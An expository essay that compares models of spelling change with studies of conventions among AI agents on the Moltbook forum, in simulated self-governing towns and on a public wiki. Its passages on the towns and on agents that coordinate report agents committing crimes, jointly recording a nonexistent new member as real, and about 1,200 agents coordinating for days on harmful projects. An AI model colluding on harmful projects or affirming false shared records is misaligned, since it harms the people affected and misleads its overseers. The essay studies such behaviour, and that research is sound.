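Their model has one step per year. A share c of writers are committed to one form and never change. Of the others, a share γ do what the authority recommends, and the rest copy a form at random from the books that exist, so they pick the new form with a probability equal to its share, n. If the committed writers keep to the old form, next year's share of the new one is

(1 − c)[γ + (1 − γ)n].

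The new form approaches a resting level, and each year its distance from that level is multiplied by (1 − c)(1 − γ). The last column below gives the half-life, calculated from the fitted values with the formula for averaging agents.

| Change | Promoted by | γ | c | Years to close half the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *quando* to *cuando*, and 22 others | the Academy | 0.2 | 0.6% | 3 |
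| *centre* to *center*, and 899 others | dictionaries | 0.02 | 0.3% | 30 |
| *solo* to *sólo* ("only") | no authority | 0.003 | 2% | 30 |
| *-se* to *-ra*, 1,571 verbs | no authority | about 0 | 0.5% | 140 |
| *rubbish* to *garbage*, and 45 others | no authority | about 0 | 0.2% | 350 |

After an Academy reform the new spelling spread abruptly, and the old one survived at a low level, mostly in reprints and historical works. The change took about as long in 1954 as in 1815, though the books for 1954 contain almost sixty times as many words. The American spellings rose more smoothly and at different times. *Behavior* overtook *behaviour* almost a century before *behaviors* overtook *behaviours*. The ending *-ra* took two centuries to rise from about 20 to about 80 per cent of uses.

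The committed writers in these fits make up 2 per cent or less, whereas Centola and colleagues' players kept their established name against committed minorities of up to 21 per cent. The difference comes from how the uncommitted people copy. The players followed the majority of their recent encounters, but a writer who copies in proportion uses a rare form with a probability equal to its share. Proportional copying does not protect the old form, so any committed minority wins if it persists for long enough.

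The comparison is somewhat biased toward authority because Amato and colleagues studied only changes that succeeded, leaving out reforms that writers ignored. They aligned the Spanish spellings by the year of the reform but the American ones by the year each overtook its rival, so the fit does not test whether dictionaries started the change. *Sólo* also makes the classes harder to separate, because committed writers changed its spelling as fast as dictionaries changed American spelling.

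### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a forum like Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed its first 100 days, which covered about 179,000 agents and 3.1 million posts.

Attention became very unequal almost at once. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured inequality over the first twelve days with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and 1 when one account has everything. It was 0.60 for posts written and 0.99 for upvotes received. Over a later 30-day period, *MoltGraph* (2026) found that the top 1 per cent of agents received 29 per cent of all engagement.

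Few agents replied to those who wrote to them. Price and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of ties were reciprocal, but their data covered only comments made directly on posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined the network of replies and found that 20 per cent of ties were reciprocal, compared with 30 to 70 per cent in some human networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, also describes communication on Moltbook as mostly one-to-many.

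In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ranked the agents by influence each day and found that only a few stood out, and that these changed from day to day. Attention can be very unequal at any moment and still shift quickly between accounts.

The same study tested whether agents influence one another. The researchers compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the twenty it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the one it had commented on. To allow for topics that everyone was discussing, the researchers repeated the comparison with random posts from the same day, and the results were nearly the same. Agents also moved no further towards their own popular posts, or away from their unpopular ones, than they did when the vote scores were shuffled. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human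 Social Networks* (2026), which asked whether moods spread between agents, likewise concludes that agents may not fully reproduce the contagion known among people.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reached the opposite conclusion. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on their community's norms and enforce them.

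*Attraction, Not Adaptation* measured how similar agents' posts were within 42 communities over 18 weeks. Posts became more similar in 23 communities, and the trend was statistically significant in 12. They became significantly less similar in eight others, most of which were large or had a high turnover of members. In the communities that converged, agents who had been active for at least ten weeks did not grow more alike. Newcomers already resembled the community they joined. On a scale where 1 means the same content, their first posts scored 0.47 against that community's average post and 0.34 against the average post of a randomly chosen community. Agents who fitted in also posted more often and stayed slightly longer, for an average of 3.7 weeks instead of 3.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the communities converged by sorting agents rather than changing them.

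### Ten agents and a constitution

Nothing on Moltbook requires the agents to decide anything together. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reason to do so in five simulated towns, each with ten agents, which ran for 15 days. The agents had to keep up their energy to survive, and could propose laws, vote on them and spend shared resources. The researchers supplied a constitution and a rule that proposals pass with 70 per cent of the vote, but assigned no tasks. Only the language model differed between the towns.

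| Model | Survivors | Voting | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | moderate, with real dissent | rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within four days | a few proposals | many |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | none | few |
| All four models mixed | 3 | the most votes, about half in favour | many early, then a plateau |

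The Claude agents kept their institutions going to the end, but their 98 per cent approval vote is hard to interpret. Ten copies of one model may approve a proposal because they have persuaded one another or because each would have approved it alone. The mixed town, whose agents ran on different models, voted more but agreed less. Agents also behaved differently there than copies of the same model did in a town of their own. Since roles and rules were the same, this is evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on the other agents around it, though there is only one published run per town. The models differ in much besides ability, so comparing the towns does not show whether abler agents govern themselves better.

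Agents can also agree on something that isn't true. In the mixed town, the survivors passed a proposal to create a new member, and the town's records listed the proposal as carried out. No new agent ever appeared, but the survivors wrote a welcome protocol for it and published a letter to it. Agents can also agree on a harmful course of action. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated for days on harmful projects in July 2026.

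### Telling influence from resemblance

Agents in the field may act alike because they copied one another or because common training gave them the same prior, which experiments with single agents have measured. They may also be responding to a common cause, such as the same news or the same operator, or similar agents may have gathered in the same place. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas proved in 2011 that records of behaviour in a network are not, in general, enough to distinguish the gathering of similar agents from influence.

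Suppose the agents on a forum write either "OK" or "okay", and 70 per cent of all uses are "OK". Two agents picked at random then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. Four different processes could lie behind the same total:

| Process | Two agents on the same page agree | Two agents on different pages agree | An agent from an "OK" page, moved to an "okay" page, writes |
|---|---|---|---|
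| All share a habit of writing "OK" 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | "OK" 70% of the time |
| Each agent copies its page | 100% | 58% | "okay" |
| Each agent has a fixed form and joins pages that use it | 100% | 58% | "OK" |
| Each page's agents have one operator, who chose the form | 100% | 58% | "OK" |

Comparing pages rules out a shared habit as the only cause, but it cannot separate the other three possible causes. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what an agent does when its surroundings change.

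In June 2026, AI agents began writing on a small public wiki that was not built for them. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The wiki's logs record which text each agent could see before it wrote. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that newcomers copied features in proportion to how common they were in the visible text. For example, if six of the last thirty usernames contained "Scout", about one newcomer in five put "Scout" in theirs.

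The same was true of 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "relay" and "bridge". On 348 occasions, one form was more common on the agent's page and the other was more common in recent use across the wiki. The agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time, whereas a shared habit would have led them to favour the same form on every page. Some agents had already used one form themselves when they came to a page that favoured the other. With near-synonyms, they switched to the page's form 77 per cent of the time, which sorting cannot explain. With typographic habits and terms coined on the wiki, they switched only about half the time.

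Common training still showed. An agent that saw only "confirmed" on its page wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time. De Marzo and colleagues therefore give each form a floor, the chance that an agent writes it without having seen it. If the floors for two forms are μ and ν, and a share p of the visible uses have the first form, an agent writes the first form with probability

μ + (1 − μ − ν)p.

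This has the same structure as the model of spelling, with habits instead of committed writers. In a group that mixes fully, the share drifts towards μ/(μ + ν), whichever form came first. With floors of 14 and 7 per cent, that is two-thirds. Where the floors are near zero, as for terms invented on the wiki, the group does not drift back to a set share, so the first writers have a lasting effect.

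The wiki suggests another explanation for the Moltbook results. An agent that reads a community's posts and copies them before writing its first post would also seem to resemble the community from the start. It would have little left to adapt, so long-standing members would not converge further. The comparison of twenty posts before and after a comment would also miss this copying if it lasted only while the page was in front of the agent. The Moltbook evidence is therefore stronger against lasting influence than against influence in general.

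Timing can help separate these explanations. An agent can copy only what others have already written, while a common cause can act at the same moment on agents that have never met. The effects of common training appear in an agent's first move. On Moltbook, software wakes the agents at regular intervals, so a post at an irregular time suggests that a person prompted it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used this to separate human influence from the agents' own activity, and checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown of the site. Such checks matter because nobody had reliably verified which accounts were agents. Price and colleagues found fourteen accounts, many with similar names, promoting a cryptocurrency called Nano in the same few communities. The accounts may have influenced one another, or one person may have set them all up.

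Logs of what each agent read would be even better than the wiki's record, which shows only what was visible. Agents may have gathered on the same pages and used similar words because they were working on related tasks.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how the same agents behave together and apart. In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave a first upvote to randomly chosen comments on a website where people rate one another's comments. These comments ended with ratings about 25 per cent higher than the rest. Because the comments were chosen at random, their quality could not explain the difference. The owner of a platform for agents could run the same test. The owner could also start two exact copies of an agent and let only one see what other agents had written, which is impossible with people.
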